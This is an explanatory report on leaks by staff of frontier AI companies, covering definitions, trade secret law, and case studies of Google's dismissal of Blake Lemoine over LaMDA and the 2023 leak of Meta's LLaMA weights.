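# Leaks and unauthorized disclosures by staff of frontier AI companies

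## What counts as a leak from an AI company?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They keep much of their work confidential, but some of it gets out. Since 2022, a Google engineer has gone public with his belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, the files of Meta's LLaMA model have spread across the internet, and OpenAI has twice dismissed researchers, in 2024 and 2026, amid allegations that they mishandled information.

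In the broad sense, a leak happens whenever confidential material reaches someone not authorized to see it, however it gets there and whether or not anyone intended it. An unauthorized disclosure is a narrower category, in which someone with legitimate access passes the material on without permission. Theft by an outside hacker is a leak but not an unauthorized disclosure.

Usage is much less tidy than this. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of leaks from the US government, found no settled definition among scholars or journalists. He defines a leak, for his purposes, as an insider giving confidential information to the press, outside any formal process, and expecting to stay anonymous. This excludes spies, because they don't give their information to the press, and employees who publish under their own names. Pozen also argues that much leaking falls between full permission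 and none. He was writing about national security secrets and claims only that some of his arguments may carry over to other institutions. A similar case at a company might be a vice-president telling a reporter about a coming product, with the chief executive quietly pleased and nobody looking for the source.

### What the companies keep secret

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with ordinary software. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, explained why a thief would want them. Training was reported at the time to have cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's figures, running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A rival with the weights would get the benefit of the whole investment for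 the cost of running the model. The developer could not monitor or restrict an attacker's copy, and the danger to the public grows with what the model can do. None of this applies once a company has published its weights for anyone to download, as several developers do.

Model weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and somebody may notice. The model architecture, which is the internal design before training, is far less information. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize it, and that many more staff need to know it.

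The same goes for training methods. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) group architectures with training recipes, ways of cleaning data and other know-how. They note that better methods of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. A company that had obtained the technique before its publication could have made each of its own models more usable. Such methods are of little use without chips, data and engineers, though, so well-equipped rivals and states gain more from them than a lone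 hacker does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the public loses when such methods spread, and they leave the question open.

The number of employees who can see this material varies by company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to the company's code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, Reuters via NDTV, 2026). OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository does not contain the weights.

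Plans for unreleased products are a more ordinary kind of business secret. A rival who learns of a launch early can rush out a competing product or change a price, but the information is worthless to them after launch day. Attackers have little use for it, and the public has little at stake unless it shows that a company plans to release something its own staff think is unsafe.

Security incidents are harder to classify. An account of a break-in may show the next attacker which defence failed, and it may frighten off customers. RAND accepts that companies have security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. It also warns that when a company's responsibilities extend beyond its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far outside the firm. So policymakers and the public have reason to know about security failures, even when the company has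 grounds for keeping them quiet.

Internal safety findings are the results of a company's own tests for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour. An attacker might learn from them which kinds of misuse work, and a rival might learn how advanced a model is. The public probably has a stronger claim to these findings than to anything else on the list, because they bear directly on whether a product is safe.

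Outsiders see only part of what happens inside AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including whether they report major security incidents and how they protect their model weights from theft. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may be due to rewritten questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies tend to publish safety test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that examines models or safety practices, test a model before release. An employee who has seen the full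 results may therefore know things that nobody outside the company can check.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

Trade secret law is one of two legal tools that companies use to protect confidential material, and the two differ in what they cover. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Information in any form can qualify, including a formula, a plan, a prototype or a piece of code. Facts that an employee has merely memorised may also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Reverse engineering and independent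 discovery are lawful, so a rival may work out a method by studying a product on sale.

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract to keep specified information confidential. Asking staff to sign one is a simple way to show reasonable care over a trade secret, according to Justia's *Non-Disclosure Agreements Legally Protecting Trade Secrets*, a guide for businesses. But Gordon (2021) explains in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Trade Secrets* that the law defines what counts as a trade secret, and the parties to a contract cannot widen that definition. A safety test that embarrasses a company may fall under its non-disclosure agreements and still have no commercial value to a rival. An employee who passes it on may have broken a contract without taking a trade secret, and some statutes protect reports to the authorities even where an agreement forbids them.

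### Five acts that people call leaks

Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it. Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives workable instructions for making a toxin, her managers release it anyway, and she writes to a regulator. This broad definition is close to Near and Miceli's from 1985. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, calls theirs perhaps the most frequently used. An article from the University of Manitoba on government leaks defines whistleblowing more narrowly, as good-faith disclosure through authorised procedures. Under that definition, the tester would not be a whistleblower if she wrote to a newspaper instead. The broad definition suits AI companies better because it does not assume that the authorised procedures work. Whistleblowing need not involve a leak. If the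 tester had taken her results to the company's board instead, nothing would have reached an outsider.

A leak to the press is defined by who receives the information, and leakers' reasons vary. An engineer who is angry about a reorganisation might tell a journalist that the next model is three months late, without warning of any danger. Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, a typology of leaks by government officials, lists whistleblowing to the press as the last resort of frustrated civil servants, alongside leaks that serve ego, goodwill or spite. One leak can serve several of these purposes.

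Informal sharing with outside researchers often seems innocent to the person doing it. A researcher at a conference might describe an unpublished training trick to a friend at a university to get her opinion of it. The field grew out of academia, where people discuss their research openly, and NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff. The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered casual conversation and conference talks major risks that technical controls cannot remove. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to be revealed in an overheard phone call. This is the judgement of twenty participants and not a measure of actual losses.

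Theft for gain is the most familiar case in law. For example, an employee who has accepted a job with a rival copies design documents to a private account during his last month. Thieves can also be outsiders, and they may work for a government or a competitor.

In an accidental exposure, nobody intends to disclose anything. For example, an engineer might upload a folder of test results to a storage site and leave it open to the public, where a stranger finds it. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knows that a trade secret reached them by accident or mistake can still commit misappropriation by using it or passing it on, unless they learned this only after materially changing their position.

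The parties often dispute the boundaries between these acts. Suppose the researcher at the conference had described a test in which the model deceived its users, and his friend studied AI safety. He might call the conversation a warning, while his employer might call it a careless breach. The Canadian commissioner's office describes the line around whistleblowing as often "thin and fuzzy", partly because observers draw it according to the motive they perceive.

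### Six questions for each case

Since the label is so often in dispute, it helps to put the same plain questions to every case.

- What material got out? Whole weight files, a remark about a launch date and a safety memo do very different amounts of harm. Sometimes the parties disagree about whether the material was confidential in the first place.
- Who received it? A regulator, a reporter, a friend at a university and a rival company can each do different things with the same document.
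- What reason did the person give, and when? An explanation from before the dismissal is better evidence of motive than one from after it.
- What reason did the company give? A stated reason can be a pretext, meaning that it hides the real one. A company might, for instance, dismiss a critic for a small breach that it overlooks in others. A critic may also have committed a serious breach, and criticism does not excuse it.
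- Did the person try internal channels first? An attempt supports the claim that the person wanted a problem fixed. Its absence proves less, because staff may have no faith in those channels. Some OpenAI employees took security worries to its leaders and its board, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.
- Which facts have support from someone other than the two parties? Court records, contemporary documents and admissions against a party's own interest all count for more than either side's account.

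### What the public record leaves out

Companies rarely publish their investigations. When OpenAI parted with three researchers in 2026, it said they had violated company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. That explanation doesn't identify the protocol, the information or who received it. The company may have good reasons to be brief, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of a lawsuit. The former employees may be under agreements that limit what they can say in reply.

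Journalists fill part of the gap with anonymous sources, whose motives and access readers cannot judge. Pozen had the same difficulty when he interviewed about two dozen officials, almost all on condition of anonymity, and found that few would say anything interesting on the record. But he could compare their accounts with government files he obtained through freedom of information requests, which do not apply to private companies. The nearest equivalent for companies is a court case, in which each side has to produce evidence. An alleged theft that comes to trial will therefore usually leave a fuller record than a firing that neither side takes to court.

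The other limit is that researchers can study only the leaks that somebody noticed. In 2024 RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, or two on a looser reading, but that count includes only known leaks. For a few advanced attack methods, RAND relied on experts who said the methods had been used, though there was no public evidence of it.

Some leaks are also much easier to notice than others. A leak to a newspaper becomes public when the story runs, and anyone, including the company, can find a file on an open website. A remark at a party leaves no trace, and competent spies try to avoid detection. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent press leaks and accidental exposures relative to quiet sharing and espionage. They are not enough to establish what share of staff leak or which kind of leak is most common.

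Trends are just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. If more leaks come to light at OpenAI after that, it could be because staff are leaking more or because more people are looking for leaks.

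## Why did Google dismiss the engineer who said LaMDA was sentient?

Google dismissed Blake Lemoine on 22 July 2022, saying that his claims about LaMDA were unfounded and that he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies. Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had told the Washington Post in June that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system he had tested, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He said that he was in trouble for raising ethical concerns. He disclosed material under his own name and was still giving interviews about it in 2023.

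### His work on LaMDA

LaMDA stands for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, a short article on the affair, Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and had already discussed putting it into products such as Search.

Lemoine joined Google in 2015 and had worked on bias in its software, he told Futurism in an April 2023 interview. In 2021 the company was trying to decide whether LaMDA was safe enough for public products, and bias was one of many concerns. The safety team asked around for someone who knew the subject, and Lemoine's manager offered him. For one quarter, his job included talking to LaMDA, noting anything objectionable and reporting it to the people who built the system, who could then retrain it. Nothing suggests that Google also let him show LaMDA's answers to outsiders, which makes his later disclosure unauthorized.

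Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, went beyond his assignment by asking LaMDA about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he told NPR in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022). He told the Post that he had concluded LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", according to Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022). He also said he had tried to run experiments to prove it and that senior executives had rebuffed him.

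### Google's review

Lemoine put his case to colleagues in a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient? - an Interview", which he wrote with an unnamed collaborator. It included a transcript that ZDNet's *Sentient?* estimates at roughly 5,000 words. According to TweakTown, the document was headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know".

Two senior people at Google, vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and head of responsible innovation Jen Gennai, considered Lemoine's evidence and rejected it, according to Prater's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), which drew on the Post's story. A Google spokesperson said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him that there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". Google told NPR that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked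 to LaMDA and nobody else had claimed that it seemed alive. In July the company added that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews (1News, *Google axes software engineer claiming AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). These seem to have been checks on the product in general, so they are weaker evidence about how Google handled Lemoine's complaint.

Lemoine, however, told NPR that one of the vice-presidents had laughed at him and said that souls "aren't the kind of things we take seriously at Google". He gave the same account in a Medium post, "May be Fired Soon for Doing AI Ethics Work", which Dazed quoted.

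The two accounts are largely compatible. Google could have investigated the claim for months even if someone there had laughed at it and the engineer never felt that the company took him seriously. The accounts differ on whether the investigation was genuine, which an outsider can't settle without seeing the review itself.

### The lawyer and the politicians

Many accounts say Lemoine hired a lawyer for LaMDA, which he said was untrue. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* (Kahn, 2022) reports that Google suspended him partly for trying to hire one. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) relays the version he gave to Wired, in which LaMDA asked him for an attorney, he invited one to his house to talk to it, and LaMDA then "chose to retain his services". Lemoine called himself "just the catalyst". He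 later told Futurism that the man was a small-time civil rights attorney who had backed off when major firms started threatening him. He also claimed that Google had sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied.

By his own account, Lemoine introduced the lawyer to LaMDA but did not retain him. That account assumes that a chatbot can retain a lawyer, which few other people would accept. It also does little to help him on confidentiality, because if it is accurate, he let someone from outside Google talk with an unreleased Google system in his own home.

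The day before his leave began, Lemoine also gave documents to a US senator's office, according to IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy*. SFist (2022) quoted the New York Times as reporting that he claimed the documents contained evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Kahn instead reports that he talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about allegedly unethical activities at Google. These may have been separate contacts, or one report may name the wrong chamber.

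### Leave, publication and dismissal

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022, the date he gave the Post and SiliconANGLE (2022) repeated. The Post ran its interview on 11 June, and he tweeted a link to the transcript on his Medium page the same day.

Several reports, including Prater's and Lodewick's, wrongly say that Lemoine was put on leave after he published the transcript. He published it after the leave began, so it cannot have been the reason for the suspension. Bloomberg reported that Google had suspended him for sharing confidential information about the project with third parties. According to IT World Canada, which relied on the Post, the breach was that he had worked with outsiders to confirm his theory. Kahn attributes a longer list of reasons to Google, including the leak, the lawyer and the conversations with lawmakers. But Google told Bloomberg that it does not comment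 on personnel matters, so it's unclear how much of that list the company would have endorsed in public. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company's AI system is sentient*, Lemoine wrote that the leave was connected to "an investigation of AI ethics concerns" that he had been raising.

Google dismissed Lemoine more than six weeks later. He announced it hours afterward while taping a podcast, according to the podcast's host in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022). This time Google commented, and *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine who claimed AI chatbot has become sentient* (Cabral) reproduced most of its statement. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had worked for many months to clarify this with him. It regretted that he "still chose to persistently violate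 clear employment and data security policies", including the need to safeguard product information. Google did not name a particular violation, but "persistently" implies more than one, so the company was probably counting the published transcript along with whatever had led to the leave.

### What became public, and what harm it did

Lemoine and his collaborator assembled the published LaMDA interview from nine separate conversations, according to TweakTown. They noted in the document that they had edited it "with readability and narrative coherence in mind", as Mind Matters' *When LaMDA "Talked" to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) pointed out.

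The leak revealed little about Google's technology. Nobody could have run or rebuilt LaMDA from a transcript, and Google had already published a research paper about the system. Outsiders got a long sample of how well an unreleased Google chatbot could hold a conversation, and learned that one engineer thought it was a person and his superiors disagreed. A rival might have learned something from the sample about Google's progress.

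Google cited the general need to safeguard product information and identified no loss to itself or anybody else. That doesn't prove there was none, because a company may not want to explain to its rivals what they could learn from a leak. It is also unclear whether the documents that went to the senator's office were more sensitive than the transcript. No public evidence shows that the disclosure caused a specific harm.

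Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, argued that the controversy took attention away from the harm AI systems can do to people. Her objection is to the effect of Lemoine's claim, so it would apply even if Google had approved the transcript. The affair may also have done some good. Kahn wrote that many AI ethicists concluded from it that companies should always make clear to people when they are talking to software.

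### Conscience or breach?

There is a good case that Lemoine was a conscientious employee who went public after running out of options inside Google. He first took his belief to his superiors, with evidence, and asked to test it. He published under his own name, and before he was dismissed he told the Post that he was standing up for what he believed was right and hoped to keep his job. His demands were fairly modest. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he wanted research into what kind of thing it was.

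The weak point in the case for Lemoine's disclosure is the claim that internal channels had failed, since Google considered his complaint and answered it. A channel can also fail when the people listening have an interest in the result, which is a fair worry when executives judge their own company's product. But if every rejection counts as a failure, any employee who loses an argument is entitled to take it outside. After the Post's story, Kahn found outside specialists almost unanimous that Lemoine was wrong. Many were probably judging from the transcript and from what they knew of similar models, so their agreement was no substitute for an independent test, but it does make it less likely that Google had buried a sound finding.

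The timing gives some support to the view that this was a plain breach of confidentiality based on a mistaken belief. Google says it discussed LaMDA's sentience with Lemoine for many months, and he kept his job throughout. By most accounts, Google suspended him only after he had involved outsiders. He hardly denied the sharing. In a tweet on 11 June, he accepted that Google might call it sharing proprietary property, and added, "I call it sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers." That defence depends on LaMDA being a coworker, and even then it isn't strong, since companies don't normally let staff publish their conversations with human colleagues about unreleased products.

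The same timing can count against Google. The leave began one day after Lemoine gave documents to a senator's office, and Kahn's list of Google's reasons includes his talks with members of Congress. Suspending someone for telling lawmakers about alleged discrimination is different from suspending him to protect a product. The later section on the law covers whether any statute would have protected him. But one day is little time to discover the contact and act on it, and Google may already have been investigating him. To show that confidentiality was a pretext, one would need to know how Google treated other staff who shared similar material without accusing the company of anything.

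Both readings are probably partly right. Lemoine seems to have acted from conviction and to have broken rules he knew about.

### Sincerity, correctness and permission

Much of the argument about Lemoine mixed up whether he believed what he said, whether it was true, and whether he had permission to share the material. These questions need different evidence.

The evidence that the engineer was sincere is strong. He told his superiors, reporters and the public that LaMDA was sentient, and he still believed it in April 2023, after the claim had led to his dismissal. But his method of testing the claim was poor. In a part of the transcript quoted by Dazed, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. The reply began with "Absolutely". A system that has learned from human dialogue will often go along with a leading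 question, so the answer was weak evidence. Whether he was allowed to disclose the document depends on Google's policies, the document's heading and any law that overrides a company's rules.

Any combination of answers is possible. If the tester in the earlier example sold her results about the dangerous model to a tabloid because she needed the money, she would be correct, but she would have no permission and little concern for the public. A press officer who tells reporters that the same model is safe, because her managers told her so, has permission and may be sincere, but she is wrong.

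Google said it fired Lemoine for violating company policies. Readers of its July statement could easily conclude that it fired him for being wrong, because the statement also rejected his claims about LaMDA. But the violations would have been the same if LaMDA had been sentient, and good intentions would not show that he had permission.

Lemoine made more than one claim, and he could have been wrong about one and right about another. The specialists who dismissed his view of LaMDA's sentience were not assessing his allegation of religious discrimination. He also told Futurism that LaMDA, which Google had trained to help users with their needs, had started to psychoanalyse them as a result, which he thought was dangerous. In the same interview he claimed that Google had been about to release a chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and had dropped it, partly because of safety concerns he raised. This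 claim rests on his word alone. If it is true, it is evidence that the internal channels he later bypassed could work, since Google had listened to him on a subject he had been asked to examine.

### The comparison with Margaret Mitchell

Bloomberg reported that Lemoine, in his Medium post about his likely dismissal, compared himself to earlier members of Google's AI ethics group, such as Margaret Mitchell, whom the company had dismissed after they raised concerns. Mitchell had co-led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. According to Kahn, Google fired Gebru after a dispute over its refusal to let her team publish a paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of model behind LaMDA. It fired Mitchell in 2021, partly for actions she had taken in support of Gebru.

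All three had challenged Google from inside and then lost their jobs. But Gebru's dispute began with a research paper that Google would not let her publish, while Lemoine's began with his belief that LaMDA was sentient, which Mitchell did not share. She wrote on Twitter that systems like LaMDA simply mimic how people speak and never develop intent. Kahn's "in part" also leaves Google's other complaints about Mitchell unstated, so her case can't show that the company uses confidentiality as an excuse to remove critics.

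Kahn thought the earlier dismissals had made Lemoine's suspension more newsworthy. They probably also made Google's explanation harder to believe, understandably, but a history of dismissing critics is weak evidence about any one dismissal. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google AI researcher, said the company had fired him after a dispute over a paper in which he criticised colleagues' work on chip design. Google said it had fired him for cause, and MIT Technology Review reported that he had waged a long campaign of harassment against two women who had worked on the research. Listing all four as silenced critics combines cases with quite different facts, some of them still in dispute.

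## How did Meta's LLaMA weights get out, and were staff involved?

Someone posted LLaMA's weights on a public file-sharing network in early March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and there is no public evidence that it was a Meta employee. The leaker appears to have had download access, which Meta had given to people outside the company.

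### Release by application

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At the time, OpenAI and Google let people use their newest models only through a website or a paid connection. Meta published a paper on how it built LLaMA and offered the weights to people who applied.

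Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers had the computing power to train such models, which made it hard for them to study faults like bias and false statements. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta made the method public but restricted the weights, and once an approved applicant had downloaded them, it relied on that person to follow the licence.

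### The torrent

The files appeared as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

Sources differ by a day on when the weights leaked. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives Friday 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions at about 9.45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, in a thread for fans of role-playing chatbots. Time zones don't explain the gap, since it was still Thursday morning in the United States. The reports may describe different posts, or the link may have taken a day to spread.

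Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying it would save bandwidth. The proposal also linked to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process. Users soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a short news article. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the ones Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

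### Who leaked it

Whoever made the torrent either had permission to download the weights or got them from someone who did. The approved applicants are the obvious candidates. Meta's own staff must have had copies too, so an employee could have done it, but no known document, witness or dismissal implicates one. Meta later dismissed staff over leaks to the press, but that is a separate matter.

Meta has said little about how the weights got out. Its spokespeople said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could describe applicants who lied about themselves, recipients who passed the files on, or both. The company refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

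The most specific clue is Analytics India Magazine's report that the leaker left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leakers. If that is true, the copy probably came from an outside recipient, because Meta would have had less reason to tag a copy on its own servers. But this clue is also the least secure, since the magazine gave no source and neither The Verge nor CyberScoop reported it.

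Two later documents touch on Meta's own role. In *Complaint*, their lawsuit against Meta for training LLaMA on their books, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) wrote that the company had not disclosed "what role it had, if any, in the leak". This is an allegation, and the complaint offers no evidence that Meta was involved. Two US senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks in a letter to Meta, but they accused the company of carelessness.

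This leak is hard to classify because nobody has established who posted the files or how they got them. An approved researcher who posted them would have made an unauthorized disclosure, but not as a member of Meta's staff. Someone who lied on the application form to get the files never had legitimate access, which is closer to theft. The motive is also uncertain. The joke about bandwidth suggests contempt for the application process, but the person who made it may not have been the leaker.

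### Why many recipients make a leak likely

Simple arithmetic shows why a release like this was fragile, whoever was responsible. Suppose a company gives its weights to N recipients, and each one leaks them with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that any one recipient keeps the files private is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one leak is:

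1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 recipients has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance that all keep the secret is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of a leak is about 9.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers, including recipients who are ten times more reliable. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that a given recipient leaks.

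| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. Better vetting helps, but giving the files to ten times as many people roughly cancels a tenfold drop in each person's chance of leaking them.

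The relevant figure is how many people had the files by 3 March, but Meta has not published how many people it approved. When it announced LLaMA's successor in July, it reported more than 100,000 requests for the first model, but most of them probably came after the leak.

The formula also assumes that recipients are alike and act independently, and neither is quite true. Differences between recipients raise the chance of a leak. If 999 recipients would never leak and one certainly would, the average risk is still one in a thousand, but a leak is certain. Correlated behaviour lowers the chance. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, it stays at one in a thousand however many people have the files. Differences between recipients seem the more realistic complication for LLaMA, because someone who intended to leak the weights could have applied through the form open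 to researchers around the world.

### Takedowns and a public defence

Meta tried to remove the copies while defending its decision to share the model. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that the company had shared earlier language models with researchers in the same way and believed its strategy allowed it "to balance responsibility and openness".

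The takedown requests relied on copyright. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told users that Meta considered one LLaMA page an unauthorized distribution of its property, and asked both sides to discuss it in public. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights.

On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta wrote to GitHub about llama-dl, a program that helped people download the leaked files. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) alleged that all or most of other users' copies of the project infringed too. GitHub therefore acted against the whole network of 403 projects.

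None of this affected the torrent, and Kadrey and colleagues wrote in July that the models were still circulating. They also argued that Meta could not claim sole copyright in a model it had trained on other people's books. If a court agreed, the legal basis of the notices would be weaker.

Some outsiders blamed Meta for the result. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in "the worst place of all", because most of the public still couldn't easily use it but any malicious person who looked for it could. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, was more worried about the leaker's effect on other researchers, and told The Verge that disrespecting a company's good-faith attempt to share its technology would make it harder for others to release theirs.

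### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They described the spread of the model as regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk that the weights would go beyond the approved researchers. Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

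The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and what safeguards it had used against onward sharing. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own systems. Keeping the weights there would have made a leak much less likely, but the senators acknowledged elsewhere in the letter that some kinds of research and testing are harder to do in a closed system than with the full model.

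The senators' questions are good, and the arithmetic above supports the word "predictable". The charge that Meta assessed nothing is less certain, because the senators inferred it from what Meta had published, and a company can assess a risk without publishing the assessment. They asked for answers by 15 June. According to Kadrey and colleagues, a month after the letter Meta had still not disclosed who had received the model or how it decided who was eligible.

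### What people did with the weights

The leak first let hobbyists run the model on their own hardware. The smallest version initially needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, Analytics India Magazine reported, but users reduced this until it ran on an ordinary gaming card. Simon Willison, a computer scientist, ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In Meta's own tests, that version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many benchmarks.

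LLaMA was still awkward to use because Meta had not fine-tuned it (trained it further) to answer users helpfully in conversation, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. People with the weights could do this themselves. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, a LLaMA variant that follows instructions, but held back its weights while discussing their release with Meta.

Some people feared misuse. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous feature.

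The documented cases from those first months are much milder. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. The senators' letter mentions people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It also mentions Alpaca, whose public chatbot went offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators added that LLaMA would write a message from a pretend son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but they did not cite any fraud committed with LLaMA.

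It's also unclear whether any of this required the leak. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, and the Stanford team seems to have worked within Meta's rules. The letter does not specify whether the Tinder users had leaked copies. The senators were criticising the whole release, so they did not need to separate the leak's effects from what Meta's approvals would have allowed anyway.

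Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers whom The Verge quoted that week, were sceptical of the fears. They pointed out that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases, excluding student cheating and spam websites, which they didn't count as malicious. That was fair in March 2023, but it is limited evidence about LLaMA, because Meta could not monitor the copies and fraudsters have no reason to disclose which model they used.

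### From Llama 2 to Muse

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and this time allowed commercial use. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that an acceptable use policy still barred uses such as fraud and harassment. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests within a week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

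The leak may have contributed to Meta's decision to release Llama 2 more openly. By July, controlled access had failed once and outside developers had shown what they could do with the weights, so Meta would have had less to gain from restricting the next model. But Meta had presented LLaMA from the start as part of a commitment to open science, and it cited demand from researchers and the benefits of open innovation as its reasons for releasing Llama 2. Nobody has produced evidence from inside the company that the leak influenced the decision.

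Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes a change in Meta's open-weight strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. That December, Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that Meta might keep its next model's weights private and that managers had told some employees to stop discussing open source in public. Meta later returned to closed models for a time, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, which reported in August 2026 that the company had published the weights of a small model that runs on a laptop. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

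In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, according to The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A leak of Meta's closed weights would probably matter more than LLaMA's did.

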